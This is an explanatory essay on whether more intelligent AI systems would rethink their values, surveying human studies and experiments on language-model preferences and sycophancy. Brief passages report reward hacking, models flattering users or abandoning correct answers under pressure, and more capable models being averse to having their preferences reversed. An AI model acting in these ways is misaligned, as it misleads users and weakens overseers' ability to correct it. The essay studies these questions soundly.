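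Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but they attribute this to deliberate safety training. Someone who expects intelligence to bring morality may therefore be right about today's products only because of that training, and may misjudge a capable model whose developer skipped it. The participants expected OmegaAI to become kinder even though they knew almost nothing about it, so how natural this outcome seems is poor evidence that it would happen.

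### What a machine might have instead

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, by Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, traces human values to internal stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Fear and attachment work similarly, and people share them because they have common ancestors. An AI system has no body to keep alive, and developers select it for being useful. Heylighen concludes that it has only "acquired preferences". When a woman asks herself whether she treats her employees badly, she can draw on pity and shame that she already feels. A language model learns by predicting text, including many descriptions of pity, and can produce the same considerations she would, but that doesn't show that they would motivate it.

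People also depend on the goodwill of others about as powerful as themselves. They treat animals, which have no such power over them, much worse. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that the norms and institutions that constrain people do not constrain AI systems. A very powerful AI system might need people's approval as little as people need the approval of animals.

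Conflicting motives are easier to find in machines. People tend to notice their values when two of them conflict. A language model learns from writers who disagree about nearly everything, and its developers then train it to be both helpful and harmless, aims that conflict when a user asks how to make a bomb. Häggström's paperclip maker has only one goal, so no such conflict would prompt it to reconsider that goal.

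Children spend nearly two decades being asked to justify what they do, which changes them. Language models go through something faintly similar. After learning to predict text, they usually undergo reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. But people often prefer answers that flatter them, so this can teach a model to please people rather than to have good reasons. After training ends, conversations don't alter the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. If a user argues a model out of a moral view, the model will normally express the old view again to the next user. Such a change fails the endurance test for reflective revision unless someone trains the model on it or the system keeps a record of it.

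Häggström suspects that when people seem to change their final goals, it is because they never knew what those goals were. A program with a goal written into its code would have no such discovery to make. Language models are more like people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Its choices implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. A model could therefore learn something about its own preferences, as a person can, but it would need some further reason to change them.

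### How a narrow range can mislead

The most and least able people in the human studies differ little in intelligence compared with how much possible machines differ. A range this narrow can hide a strong trend, a problem statisticians call range restriction.

Suppose that across a very varied set of minds, intelligence correlates at .60 with concern for others, and that people's intelligence varies only a fifth as much as it does across the whole set. If the trend is a straight line and the scatter around it is the same everywhere, the correlation among people will be

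r(people) = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where r is the correlation in the whole set and u is the ratio of the two spreads. With r = .60 and u = .2, this gives .15. In the whole set, about 70% of the more intelligent half would be above the median in concern. Among people only 55% would be, and a psychologist might reasonably report that intelligence hardly matters.

The same formula run backwards can produce a strong trend that doesn't exist. A human correlation of .20 becomes .71 in a set of minds whose intelligence varies five times as much, but only if the trend stays linear across that wider range. Children grow by roughly six centimetres a year between the ages of 2 and 12, and extending that line to age 40 would predict adults more than three metres tall. If more intelligent people change their values mainly because college affects them more, there is no obvious reason for the trend to continue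 in machines, which don't attend college.

We therefore can't infer from the human data whether minds far more intelligent than any person would rethink their values. The remaining evidence is how machines come to have values and what researchers find when they measure those values.

### Inheriting values from human writing

Some alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems want what people intend, think others dismiss the human evidence too quickly. People are the only minds known to have acquired concern for much weaker beings, as some vegetarians have for animals. Evolution produced a way of learning through which people acquired this concern during their lives, rather than building it directly into their brains. Engineers learned about flight from birds without having to breed them, and they might likewise learn from people how a mind comes to care about others.

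This is a good reason to study people, but nobody knows which part of human learning produces concern for others, so we can't tell whether a machine's training includes it. Language models have a more direct connection to human reflection, because they learn from diaries, apologies and philosophy papers in which people reconsider what they want. But they also learn from texts in which people make excuses, so a model that picks up human habits of reflection will presumably also pick up the habit of defending the values it already has.

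Heylighen makes a stronger claim, that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models at all. He argues that no intelligent system can consider every option, so it needs a sense of what is relevant. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, for example, there are 10,000⁵⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, possible 500-word answers. Animals get their sense of relevance from evolved values, and language models get theirs from human writing, which mixes knowledge and values. Heylighen therefore thinks that a language model asked to maximize paperclip production would never suggest using human flesh, because hardly any writer would suggest it.

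The evolutionary half of this argument doesn't apply to AI systems, as Heylighen himself holds, because they did not evolve to survive. The half about writing is somewhat convincing for a model that mostly continues human text. It is less convincing once developers train the model by reward, because that training strengthens whatever succeeds at the task, whether or not a human writer would have thought of it.

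Heylighen calculates that a chess game offers about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, far too many to search. Yet chess programs beat the best human players, and some learned which positions tend to lead to a win only by playing against themselves. These programs can pick out what is relevant even though their only goal is winning. Heylighen grants that a developer could impose a single goal on a language model, but he expects the result to be less intelligent and prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting loopholes in the measure of success. He may be right about the loss of intelligence, since the world is much messier than a chessboard, but reward hacking is itself a way for training to produce aims that nobody intended.

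Knowing human values also differs from acting on them. Writing a convincing poisoner, for example, requires knowing what a poisoner wants. A model learns many human motives, good and bad, from text, and later training influences which of them guide its behaviour.

### Do more capable models have more settled values?

Language models vary enormously in capability, so they offer the wide range that people don't. Mazeika and colleagues compared 23 of them on 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it would prefer, then looked for a single set of values that would reproduce its answers. In their statistical model, the value of each outcome is a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is

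P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability. If two outcomes have means of 1.0 and 0.4 and spreads of 0.5 (invented figures), the model should choose the first about 80% of the time.

The more capable a model was, the better such a set of values fitted its choices. Weaker models more often had circular preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The largest did so less than 1% of the time. More capable models also had more similar values, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because they learned from overlapping text. The models could therefore have come to share values without reasoning their way to them.

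Mazeika and colleagues described to models futures in which their preference between two outcomes had reversed. More capable models were more averse to having their strong preferences reversed. Häggström would predict roughly this of an agent that judges a new goal by its current ones. But Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show models actively resisting anyone who tries to change them. As in a one-time survey of people, the researchers also didn't follow any single model as it reconsidered its preferences.

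Choosing between imaginary outcomes has no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they chose. When the tasks were questions from the website Quora, more capable models again made circular choices less often (r = −.67) and had stronger preferences (r = .51). With professional tasks, the evidence on circular choices was weaker. Some models tended to pick whichever option was in a certain position, and without them the correlation among the remaining 13 models was only −.25, which could be chance. Dropping those models narrowed the range of ability, which tends to weaken a correlation, but a few weak models whose choices depended little on what the options were may also have created most of the trend.

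The models agreed closely on which kinds of question they preferred, but less on which professional tasks they preferred. All 20 tended to avoid questions that called for an ethical judgment. When they could write about anything, they wrote essays on subjects such as memory and silence, and another model labelled 84% of their essays "contemplative". Human writing has evidently given them a reflective manner, but writing such essays isn't the same as examining their own goals.

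Coherence also depends on what researchers ask. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Yamin and others that found only moderate coherence in models' choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026), models estimated how much a person would pay for various things, and no single set of values could reproduce their answers. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, not reporting their own.

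### Do these preferences affect what models do?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, confirmed that seven models had coherent preferences. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular cause if the work won a competition. If the preferences worked as motives, a model should write better for a cause it had ranked highly. Other AI models judged the texts in pairs without knowing which prompt had produced each one. The table leaves out ties.

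| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| A cause the model ranked high, against one it ranked low | 51% |
| A plea to do well, against no plea | 77% |
| "You are world-class", against "you are skilled" | 61% |
| A harmful cause, against no cause | 41% |

A plea was enough to make the models write better, so they were evidently capable of it, but their own ranking of the causes had no detectable effect on how well they wrote. A coherent set of choices is therefore weak evidence that a model has goals in the sense relevant to the orthogonality thesis. Harmful causes did affect the work, perhaps because developers train models not to help with them.

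Preferences may still affect conduct in other ways. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and others in which models' refusals and advice about donations matched their preferences, but those preferences had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks. However, acting on a preference is different from revising it.

### Arguing with a model

If capability made models better at reflection, more capable models should be persuaded by good arguments but not by bad ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), stronger models were much less likely than weaker ones to give up a moral position when everyone else in a discussion opposed it. But the weaker group contained only two models, and the stronger models were also newer, so something else about recent training could explain the difference.

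*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports tests of nine models under misleading pressure. Models that knew more facts gave in less often on factual questions (rank correlation −.78), but on moral questions the correlation was .03. Nine models are too few to rule out a modest trend on moral questions, but the contrast suggests that what helps a model stick to a fact doesn't necessarily help it stick to a moral judgment.

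Firmness is also hard to measure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3 abandoned correct answers under pressure more often than its GPT-4.1 did (18% against 13%), but GPT-4.1 had leaned so heavily towards agreement from the start that it had little room to agree more. A firm model may also reject valid corrections. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, accepted 99% of valid corrections of factual errors, while the much more capable GPT-4o accepted 85%. The small model would probably have accepted many bad corrections too, so neither figure alone shows which model was better at weighing reasons.

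Developers can make more lasting changes to a model's values than users can. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that careful prompting can shift some values, while others withstand partial retraining and change only if developers train the model again from the beginning. In these experiments, even a complete and permanent change would fail the test of cause, because the researchers chose and imposed the new values, and the model's own evaluation played no part.
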